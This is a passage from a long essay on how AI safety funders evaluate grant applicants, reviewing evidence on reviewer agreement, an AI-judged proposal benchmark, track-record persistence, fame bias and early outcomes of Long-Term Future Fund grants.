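But a rejection isn't always evidence against an applicant. If the first fund had chosen at random because it had no time to read applications, 10% of the people it rejected would still be strong. One evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund had doubts about an applicant, found that another funder had already funded the applicant, and later became fairly sure that none of the worries had come true. The same evaluator warned against assuming that every rejected project is bad, since independent funders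 can support unusual projects that others overlook.

Someone from Manifund doubted that the problem of harmful projects deserved much effort, for the same reason that hits-based funders tolerate failures. This is right if the failures are harmless. In their example, one project out of 100 is worth 1,000 units and four do 100 units of harm each, which leaves a gain of 600. But if two projects were worth 1,000 units each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, the fund would lose 1,000. Newcomers with small grants will rarely do harm on that scale, so a funder can be fairly relaxed with them. She should still take five minutes to ask every applicant who else has considered the project and whether she may contact them.

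### What a trial costs mentors and newcomers

Mentoring time may be scarcer than money. If a senior researcher spends two hours a week with each newcomer for twelve weeks, and one newcomer in ten is strong, she spends 240 hours, or six working weeks, for each strong researcher she finds. In the example above, the perfect trial gained 0.5 units per newcomer, so it would be a net loss if the time spent mentoring each newcomer were worth more than that.

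Some of those hours also improve the newcomers who aren't exceptional, and today's fellows can mentor later ones. That is a decent reply if you expect the field to keep growing for ten years, but it is less convincing if you think the most important work has to happen in the next two. Small grants without a mentor don't use up those hours, but a newcomer working alone may fail because of problems a mentor would have spotted in a week.

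A failed first grant can also hurt the newcomer. BlueDot's transition grants can't be combined with even a part-time job, so a grantee may have to quit her job. If the project goes badly, she has lost that income and has a poor track record instead of none. At the Long-Term Future Fund, mediocre results from an earlier grant are a common reason for rejecting a new application.

One bad project should lower the estimate of her ability only a little, but evaluators may well overreact to it, just as they give one famous paper too much credit. So she has good reason to prefer a trial she can do part-time. Robi Rahman, another past Coefficient grant recipient, used a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree. Rahman later joined the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

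### When the allowance should end

The label "early-career" can become a permanent excuse. A researcher may move between fellowships for years, and each new funder sees someone promising who hasn't had a proper chance yet.

Suppose a strong researcher has a 60% chance of finishing something worthwhile in a year of full-time funded work, and anyone else has a 30% chance. If a newcomer starts with a 10% chance of being strong, a year without a worthwhile result lowers that chance to 6%. After two such years it is 3.5%, and after three it is 2%. One unproductive year is therefore weak evidence against a newcomer, but after three the newcomer is much less likely to be strong than a new applicant.

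NIH ends its allowance after ten years or at the first substantial grant, whichever comes first. Smaller awards don't end it, and NIH considers extensions for childbirth, illness and other interruptions. Ending it at the first substantial grant makes sense in AI safety too, because the researcher then has a record to judge. Ten years is far too long for a field in which a fellowship lasts twelve weeks, and counting from the degree would exclude Bergal's physicist.

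An evaluator would do better to measure a newcomer's experience by time spent on funded full-time research in the new field. After about a year of that research, the evaluator should stop lowering the bar and stop offering trial grants. The evaluator can keep using substitutes for a track record after that, but they should count for less with each project the researcher finishes. A failed first project can also be part of the record if the researcher explains what she tried and why it didn't work. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down one applicant who had taken an earlier research grant and reported no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why there were none.

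## Can experts tell good proposals from bad?

Every rule so far depends on an evaluator being able to learn something about a project's chances from the proposal. People who trust realism checks think she learns a lot, while people who would rather fund strange ideas or choose projects by lottery think she learns very little. Most of the evidence comes from medical research. It addresses whether experts agree with each other about a proposal and whether the proposals they prefer turn out better, which are easy to confuse.

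Agreement between reviewers is easier to study, because researchers only have to show the same proposal to several people. The usual measure is *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals rather than from who read them. It ranges from 0, where knowing one reviewer's score doesn't help you guess the next one's, to 1, where all reviewers of a proposal give it the same score.

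Low reliability limits accuracy, because a score can't correlate with later results more strongly than the square root of its reliability. If a reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation with later results can't exceed 0.5. High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because reviewers may all make the same mistake, such as marking down novel ideas.

### How much reviewers agree

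In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. The NIH had funded 16 of these on first submission and the other 9 only after revision. Two scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than two scores for different applications. The team concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

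Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the investigators, who was surprised that each reviewer scored consistently but that reviewers had no common way of converting the number of weaknesses into a score.

All 25 applications were good enough to win a grant eventually, so the result is good evidence that reviewers struggle to separate good applications from very good ones. It is weak evidence about whether they can recognise bad ones.

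A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers the weak applications too, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

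Specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may see more to argue about, or funders may send them the most difficult applications. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Very little came from some reviewers being more erratic than others overall, so a funder can't reduce it much by retraining or replacing a few people.

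Panels usually discuss a proposal before they settle on a score, and this makes their members agree more. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that a measure similar to reliability rose from 0.08 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards within the same panel. Between panels that had discussed the same applications separately, it was −0.05, which means that the panels did not agree with each other. If a fund's evaluators all like a proposal after an hour together, that is much weaker evidence of its quality than several people liking it independently.

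### Ten AI safety researchers and 135 proposals

The closest test in AI safety is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Its main purpose was to find out whether AI models can judge safety research, but the team first had to check whether people can.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, and each had about six minutes to do so. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four more minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

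Two pairs worked separately on each question, so the team could compare a researcher's preferences with those of two people who hadn't discussed the question with her. This avoids mistaking one pair's consensus for general agreement. The table shows how often those two people preferred the same proposal as she did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Her stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
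|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All comparisons | 53% | 49% |

At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 68% for confident judgements after discussion, but these made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. Across all comparisons, discussion didn't raise agreement. It does seem to have made confidence more informative, since a researcher who still felt sure after hearing a colleague's objections could predict fairly well what other people would think. An evaluator could reasonably act on such confident judgements and treat the rest as close to chance.

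For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was confident after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's choice in 77% of these pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Because these are the clearest cases in the collection, neither figure measures how often two evaluators would agree about a typical pair of applications.

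The team also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these. It might not fix the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress, because careful people can disagree about those things indefinitely.

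The experiment may understate how well safety researchers judge proposals. An AI model had already filtered out weaker drafts, so the proposals were probably more alike than those a real fund receives, and the researchers sometimes scored work outside their specialism. A low agreement rate also understates individual skill. If each researcher matched a shared consensus 62% of the time and they erred independently, two of them would agree only 53% of the time.

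The AI models did worse. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs when it used as much computation as possible, and in 48% when it used little. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which means it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. It seems to have given too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although it, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that.

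Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to be enough to judge proposals well. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, any one score could be off by about ten points, so small differences between models mean little. Models still have plenty of room to improve, since a perfect judge of the researchers' consensus would score about 87%, assuming the people who supplied the answers and the people who checked them made mistakes equally often. The comparison between people and models isn't quite equal, because the researchers talked to a colleague and the models worked alone.

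TASTE measures what researchers prefer. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which project in each pair did better, so a model that scored 87% would be imitating ten researchers very well, including any mistakes they share.

### Do scores predict results?

Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested reviewers' judgment in *Big names or big ideas* (2015) by comparing the scores of over 130,000 NIH-funded grants with their later results. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

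Reviewers could have got this result without reading the proposals, by favouring applicants with impressive CVs. Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publications, past grants and institutions, and the scores still predicted results. So the reviewers seem to have known something that wasn't on the CVs. They might have spotted good ideas, or known about the applicants' reputations, which can raise both scores and citations.

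A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Among the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, a productive grant had a better score than an unproductive one roughly 54% of the time (an AUC of 0.54). Almost all the useful information was in the top 2% of scores.

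Both findings can be correct because the two teams measured different things. Li and Agha estimated how much average results change as scores get worse, and with 130,000 grants they could measure even a weak trend precisely. Fang and colleagues tested how well scores separate individual grants, which scores do poorly when the trend is weak. If scores and results follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.54 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Scores would then explain less than 1% of the variation in results between grants, even though the average result would still fall steadily as scores got worse.

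The correlation also depends on the range of scores. Proposals in the top fifth differ little in score, so random variation in results outweighs the effect of those differences. On the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth would be about 0.19 across all applications. A funder who chose the top fifth by score would then get results averaging about 0.27 standard deviations better than by choosing at random, which is a real benefit but small compared with how much projects vary.

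That last step is an extrapolation, because neither team could see what the rejected applications would have produced. Citations would be an even rougher measure of value in AI safety than in medicine, because a heavily cited paper could speed up dangerous work.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical applications, with a median of 10 reviewers each. Applications with better average scores later collected more citations, but those that had divided reviewers did no better than those that hadn't. The sample is small, and it excludes the 89% of applications that panels rejected, probably including many that divided them. Still, the study gives hits-based funders no reason to treat disagreement among reviewers as a sign of a promising long shot.

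### The same ideas before and after the work

The comparison closest to AI safety is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang. In an earlier study, experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, rated research ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from people, without knowing which were which. In the new study, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, then wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

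Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Reviewers of the original ideas therefore systematically overrated one kind of proposal, and adding more reviewers would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. An idea can sound exciting on paper because nobody has yet had to make it work, and an AI model that writes fluently can produce many such ideas. This is a problem for TASTE, whose proposals all came from an AI model, and for any funder whose applicants now write with one.

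The study followed only 43 ideas, and only one researcher carried out each, so a good idea may have suffered from an unlucky assignment. The final scores were still opinions, although the reviewers could now see experiments. Even so, this design is much better than asking people to agree about a plan, and cost is the only thing stopping a safety funder from copying it. At 100 hours each, 40 projects would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's working time.

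### Spotting the worst and ranking the best

Grantmakers often say that experts can spot the worst proposals but can't rank the best ones. If that's right, it makes sense for funders to use a realism check as a first filter, but they should be much less confident in their final choice.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* appears to show that reviewers agree much more often about poor applications than about top ones. The researchers set a hypothetical funding cut-off and checked how often pairs of reviewers placed an application on the same side of it. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. More expertise made almost no difference.

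However, chance alone would produce much of that gap. Suppose two reviewers each pick 22% of applications at random as fundable. The second will agree with 22% of the first's picks and 78% of the first's rejections, because both reject most applications. The real reviewers agreed only slightly more often than this. Their scores were also further apart for poor applications than for good ones, so they could agree that a proposal wasn't worth funding while disagreeing a lot about how bad it was.

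A better argument for the claim doesn't require reviewers to be especially good at spotting bad proposals. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.23, as it does at the largest of the Norwegian funders, and a funder supports the top-scoring tenth of applications. Quality here means only the average score that a huge number of reviewers would give, and I also assume that quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves.

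| Reviewers per application | Share of the best tenth that win a grant | Share of grants going to below-average applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 17% |
| 3 or 4 | 47% | 5% |
| 11 | 65% | 0.3% |

With the typical three or four reviewers, the funder misses more than half of the best tenth of proposals but gives very little money to below-average ones and almost none to the worst tenth. These imaginary reviewers are equally error-prone about every proposal. They look good at rejecting bad ones only because those are far from the cut-off, whereas many proposals just above and below it are nearly identical in quality.

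The NIH data suggest that the common claim needs one correction, because reviewers could also pick out the few outstanding applications in the top 2%. They had most trouble with the applications just below those, which is where many funders have to decide. MATS, for example, accepts about 5.5% of applicants. If its mentors were no better than NIH reviewers, its cut-off would fall in the range where scores carried almost no information.

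This supports a loose realism check and counts against a strict one. An evaluator can reject the bottom half of the proposals without losing much, as long as the best projects don't look bad to most reviewers. If they do, as the novelty penalty suggests some might, the table's estimates are too optimistic, because extra reviewers would outvote the one person who recognized the project's value.

### Would written criteria help?

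In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had stopped operating for lack of money, published a long complaint about AI safety funders. He argued that the five largest institutional funders judged most AI governance applications by intuition, without formal written criteria. Several of them had rejected his group, which may have biased him, but he also published their emails. In one, Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's strengths and weaknesses were "an imperfect match for its activities" and gave no scores or benchmarks.

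He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where funders scored applications against a published list of criteria. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to publish a similar list with a weight for each criterion. Funders could still overrule the total score if they wrote down why.

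One grantmaker worried that applicants would chase points, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic replied that a fund can also score the quality of meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formalised criteria, but the homelessness example shows that at least one does.

Oliver Habryka had answered a similar criticism in 2024, when he defended the fund's grant for a video game that never appeared. He told donors not to expect rigorous analysis like GiveWell's for global health charities. He said nobody can do that for work on the long-term future, and that anyone who offers to is lying. In reply to the 2025 complaint, he said that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, so funds rely on part-timers, who take almost as long to recruit and assess but do much less work.

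Habryka is right that nobody can calculate how much a safety project reduces the risk of catastrophe in the way GiveWell estimates deaths prevented, but a fund can publish its criteria and their weights without that calculation. The complaint is strongest on openness. If a fund published its scores, applicants could see why they had failed, and outsiders could check whether it systematically favours research over advocacy, as the complaint's author suspected.

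But criteria probably wouldn't make the decisions much more accurate. The researchers in TASTE had a written rubric and still agreed only 53% of the time. Three of the four Norwegian funders have used the same three criteria since 2019, and their reviewers also disagree. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to bring only small gains. In-depth reviews, where the reviewer has more responsibility for an application, reduced disagreement by about 6%. One of the Norwegian funders also ran a randomised trial, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, which showed some reviewers how their scores compared with their colleagues' but didn't bring the scores closer together.

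The homelessness list also had the advantage of scoring what a programme had already done, which anyone could check by counting apartments. A research fund scoring a new proposal has no completed work to count, so its points would mostly record opinions.

Some written guidance exists. ARM Fund publishes the factors it considers, though without weights, and *some ways i think about evaluating grant applications* sets out one evaluator's own rules. One of those rules favours public collections of information, partly because they are easy to evaluate and unlikely to fail. Applicants can use a published rule like that, and critics can object that it rewards projects for being easy to judge. But after talking to grantmakers at major funders in 2026, Kim had the impression that they still had no explicit written strategy to compare proposals with.

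### Keeping records on the evaluators

If procedures can't do much, a funder could try to find the people with the best judgement and give them more of the money to allocate. This requires tracking how their past choices turned out. One evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund said in 2024 that better public reviews of old grants would be among the first things to do with more time.

*Lightcone Commons* lets funders read evaluators' assessments and watch recordings of their debates before deciding whose recommendations to follow. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This pays them for convincing funders, so it rewards accurate assessments only if funders can tell which ones are accurate. *money taste dealflow hustle trust* predicts that trust will be the main obstacle to spending the new money in AI safety. Public arguments may well help build that trust, even if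 they don't reveal who has the best judgement.

The platform also lets funders give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If the next funding round supports a project that one of them has already funded, the money first refills that person's budget. This feedback is quick, but like TASTE, it rewards people for predicting what other evaluators will like. Lightcone also encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of people whose grants later look highly impactful, which is a better test but much slower. Lightcone Commons has now decided its first round of grants, but comparing its evaluators by results will take some time.

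Manifund runs Trace, a database that lists AI safety grants alongside evaluators' dated comments. Its *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page, for example, lists 17 grants worth $26.0 million to a group that places reporters in newsrooms, followed by reviews from three named people. One of them, Mowshowitz, gave it "Confidence: Medium" in November 2025. The page doesn't score the reviewers, and it would be hard to do so from what they wrote, because saying that a group seems to be doing good work isn't a prediction that could turn out wrong.

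Even with complete records of successes and failures, it would take a long time to tell good evaluators from ordinary ones. Suppose a good evaluator's grants succeed 15% of the time and an ordinary evaluator's succeed 10% of the time. Each would need about 350 finished grants before the difference in their success rates was twice its standard error. Manifund made 234 grants in all of 2025, spread over many people. If most of the value comes from one grant in 50, the comparison would take even longer.

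Evaluators could learn faster by attaching probabilities to smaller events. For a single grant, an evaluator could record a 70% chance that the team will release its dataset by June and a 20% chance that another lab will use it within a year. The 2025 complaint credits Longview Philanthropy with including quantitative predictions in its recommendations, but says it was unclear whether Longview also made them for proposals it rejected. Predictions about small events don't test whether an evaluator knows which projects matter, but someone who keeps getting them wrong probably shouldn't be trusted to judge that either.

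Forecasts for rejected proposals would be especially useful, because other funders sometimes support those proposals. A fund could use a database like Trace to find rejected applicants who got money elsewhere, and compare what they achieved with what its evaluators had predicted. These applicants wouldn't be a random sample of its rejections, since another funder chose to support them.

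## Does past success predict later success?

Because reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, evaluators rely heavily on the applicant's record. Researchers who have succeeded tend to succeed again. They may be better at research, or an early success may have brought them money, attention and collaborators that made the next one easier. The sociologist Robert Merton described this self-reinforcing advantage in 1968 and called it the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much get more.

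Whether past winners are better researchers or just had a lucky start, a funder who backs them will see more successes than one who picks at random. If they are better, her money would have achieved less elsewhere, but if they were just lucky early on, an unknown researcher with the same help might have done equally well.

### Talent multiplied by luck

The best-known evidence that researchers really differ comes from physics. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by c₁₀, the number of citations it had ten years after publication, and modelled it as

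c₁₀ = Q × p

Here p is luck, or how promising the project happened to be, and everyone draws it from the same distribution. Q is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a career. Given equally promising projects, a physicist with a Q of 2 gets twice as many citations as one with a Q of 1.

For someone with a long record, the estimate of Q is the geometric mean of the citations to her papers divided by about 2.5, the typical value of p. If one of her 20 papers gets 100 times as many citations as each of the others, her estimated Q rises by only about 26%. Equally productive people can have very different Qs. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

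Luck still matters more than ability for any one paper. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of Q was 0.21 and the variance of luck was 0.93, so Q explains about 18% of the variation between papers. The variance of luck is about 4.4 times that of Q, close to the ratio of 4 assumed in the earlier shrinkage example.

But 18% is enough to matter to a funder looking for hits. On the same figures, a physicist with a typical Q has a 0.5% chance that any given paper will be among the most-cited 1%. For a physicist whose Q is two standard deviations above average, or about 2.5 times the typical value, the chance is 5.2%. That is about ten times as high, but about 95% of her papers will still not be hits.

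Sinatra and colleagues also found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of her publications, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper within about 20 years of their first. But this pattern stayed the same when the team shuffled the citations among each physicist's own papers, so it reflects how much physicists publish in those years rather than how good their papers are.

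If the rule holds, a researcher who has written 5 of an eventual 50 papers has a 90% chance that her best one is still to come. An evaluator therefore shouldn't give much weight to the lack of a hit in a short record. The evaluator also shouldn't assume that someone whose hit came out last year is improving, because the physicists' papers just after their biggest success did no better than those just before it.

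### What Q could be measuring

Q stayed fairly stable. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the Q calculated from the first half of their papers matched the Q from the second half, within the expected noise. That makes Q useful for prediction, but it may reflect a researcher's lasting advantages as well as her ability. Sinatra and colleagues say their model would work the same way if Q reflected things other than ability, and they couldn't tell how much it depends on a scientist's education, university or subfield. Their main sample also leaves out everyone who quit early.

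Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that repeated success could arise without differences in talent. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each, who at first collected citations at random. After that, most new citations were copied from earlier ones, and the simulation favored copying citations to scientists who already had many. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the top 25 papers, which would happen only 0.2% of the time if citations stayed random. The Q-model, which assumes that scientists differ in talent, fitted the simulated data better than a model of pure luck did, even though the simulation included no such differences.

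People do copy citations. A made-up reference, included in a publisher's template only to show the right format, collected 400 citations. Simkin accepts that citations aren't completely random, since 27% of winners of the Abel Prize, a top mathematics award, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians. So he has shown only that Q might be mostly early luck.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher can check whether the link between projects' success weakens as they get further apart in a career. If someone is simply good, her first project should predict her twentieth about as well as her second. If one success gives the next a temporary lift, projects close together should be more alike in success than projects far apart. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, ran this test on programmers who publish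 open-source packages, and measured a package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They split the programmers in half, with about 14,000 usable careers in each half, so they could check every result on people they hadn't yet looked at.

In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis, about a fifth of the tendency for one work to predict the next came from a stable personal factor, and the rest looked like momentum. However, they had filled a gap in their data from 2020 to 2022 by interpolation, which makes numbers look smoother than real ones. Without that period, the stable factor's share rose to about a third in one half of the programmers and to 100% in the other. The balance between the two explanations therefore remains very uncertain, even with a dataset five times the size of the physics one. Ibrahim and Zaki are confident only that a stable factor exists, and they think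 it includes visibility and position as well as skill.

Their results show more clearly that short records are unreliable. They randomly split each programmer's works into two halves and compared the average impact of each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.29 for programmers with at least three works and 0.53 for those with at least ten.

Programmers' past success still seems to help predict their later success since AI coding tools arrived. Among 421 programmers active both before and after ChatGPT's release, rankings in the two periods correlated at 0.30. For an earlier group, compared across a date in 2017, the correlation was 0.40, and the difference is small enough to be noise. But the data end in September 2025, so they don't cover the later tools that let one engineer move half a million lines of code to a new language in 11 days.

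Under the random-impact rule, a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. This rule has held up better than any particular interpretation of Q, a score estimated for each scientist from the citations to their papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found similar results outside science. Among programmers, the biggest hits came only slightly earlier than chance would predict. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports one exception, among academics around the time they get tenure, when their incentives change sharply.

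It's less clear how much weight recent work deserves. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods in which a person's best works come close together, while the Q-model assumes that nobody has them. If streaks are real, an excellent paper from last year is better evidence of later success than an equally good one from 2015. But the physicists' results were flat around their top papers, which is a reason not to favour recent work very strongly.

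### Founders who have succeeded before

Start-up success can be measured without citations. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) followed 8,753 founders who had raised venture capital, mostly in the 1990s, and counted a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. Other things being equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 22% for founders who had failed before and 21% for first-time founders.

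A past success raises a founder's chance of succeeding next time by nearly half, but 70% of previously successful founders still fail in their next venture. A past failure makes almost no difference, though the data probably overstate failed founders' chances because the sample includes only those who persuaded investors to back them again.

Gompers and colleagues think both explanations are partly right. Some of the skill seems to lie in choosing when and where to start. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year once were more likely to do it again, which suggests the choice wasn't only luck. In research, the equivalent would be choosing a problem just as it becomes solvable, so an evaluator could ask whether an applicant chose the problem behind her best paper or got it from a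 supervisor.

The same founders also outperformed competitors in their later ventures who had started in the same industry and year. But founders who had beaten their competitors the first time were no better at picking a good moment the second time. General talent alone doesn't explain this, because it should produce a link in both directions. Gompers and colleagues suggest that good engineers and customers prefer to work with founders who have already succeeded, an example of the Matthew effect.

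They also found that first-time founders and founders who had previously failed succeeded more often when a top venture capital firm backed them, but founders who had already succeeded did not. Top firms may be better at spotting overlooked talent, or they may give more help to people who need it. Either way, an evaluator's time is probably more useful on applicants who haven't yet succeeded.

### Just above and just below the line

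The cleanest way to measure the Matthew effect is to compare people who differ only in whether they won something. The main Dutch science funder ranks applicants for an early-career grant of €250,000 and funds everyone above a fixed line. Whether an applicant lands just above or just below the line is close to random. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

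| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, applicants who narrowly won the €250,000 grant had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed it. That difference is 40% of the gap between the best- and worst-ranked applicants. Winning the first grant therefore brought in more money, but the narrow winners were not measurably ahead in publications or citations.

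Part of the reason is that near-losers applied for the mid-career grant less often. If they had applied as often as near-winners and kept the same success rate per application, they would have won it about 15% of the time instead of 10%, closing just under a third of the gap. The rest might come from reviewers being impressed by the earlier award, or from winners having more time to write a good proposal, but Bol and colleagues couldn't tell which.

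A later replication, covering 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America, found a much weaker effect. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers later won another grant, but among those who scored close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from real differences between applicants. Winning still made people more likely to apply again, but it didn't raise their review scores. Few of these programmes had a strict cut-off, so the comparison isolates the effect of winning less well than the Dutch one, and it misses anyone who moved to a different funder.

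In both studies, early rejection discouraged people who were about as good as the winners. An AI safety fund could lose fewer of these people, at almost no cost, by telling near-misses how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest. Canada's national health research funder goes further and gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who miss out. The Matthew effect was weaker there, though the bridge grants may not be the reason.

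### One manuscript, two names

Fame may sway reviewers even if the replication is right that an earlier grant doesn't sway them much. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had a journal editor invite more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The manuscripts were identical except that they showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Smith and Inoua also helped to run the study.

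The main comparison uses 313 reviews from people whose invitations hadn't named an author.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

These differences would grow over a career. Suppose a journal rejects a paper if either of two independent reviewers recommends rejection. The manuscript would avoid rejection 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. A long list of publications is therefore partly a result of earlier fame, and an evaluator who counts papers will mistake some of the effect of fame for ability.

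Smith's name also led reviewers to rate the paper itself more highly, including on whether its data supported its conclusions. This is a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's judgements of another. It can't be a reasonable inference from a good track record, because the data were the same in every version.

The study used a single paper and an extreme pair of authors, so its results may not apply to an AI safety fund, where few applicants have a Nobel Prize. The penalty for being unknown may also be smaller in normal reviewing. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the difference from full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, though the advantage of being famous remained large.

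A name deserves more weight on a proposal than on a finished paper, because there is no finished work to read. But an evaluator can easily count it twice, by giving the plan a generous score because the applicant is well known and then adding points for track record. She can avoid this by scoring the plan without the name first and adding the record afterwards. Hiding the name also removes information that can help her understand a plan that is hard to judge on its own. Li and Agha found that NIH scores predicted results even among applicants with similar CVs, so what reviewers know about applicants isn't only a source of bias.

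### NIH stops scoring expertise separately

The NIH changed its scoring to try to limit the influence of reputation, after hearing concerns that reputational bias, positive or negative, was having "an undue influence on peer review outcomes" (NIH, 2023). Until January 2025, reviewers scored five criteria separately, two of which were the investigators and their institution. For most research project grants with later deadlines, reviewers give only two scores from 1 to 9, one for the importance of the research and one for the rigour and feasibility of the methods.

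Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers judge expertise and resources as either sufficient for the proposed work or not, and must explain any gap. This is meant to focus them on whether the team can do the project rather than how eminent the team is. They judge expertise relative to career stage, so a newcomer doesn't have to match a professor's record.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because reviewers still see who is applying and still consider expertise when giving the overall score. An applicant's reputation can still raise the scores for importance and rigour, just as Smith's name raised the ratings of his paper. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) presents interviews with panel chairs about the first rounds, but interviews can't show whether reputation now counts for less. The NIH could test this by giving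 some reviewers the same applications without names.

Judging researchers only as "sufficient" or not also discards information about how much they differ. That is sensible when most competent teams would do about equally well. A funder looking for hits would lose more, because one "sufficient" researcher can be ten times as likely as another to write a top paper.

### What became of 23 grants

There is very little direct evidence from AI safety. In 2021 an outside researcher tried to find out what happened to 23 grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in late 2018 and early 2019. He searched online for each grantee and judged whether the project had achieved what the fund paid for, or something similarly valuable.

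| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

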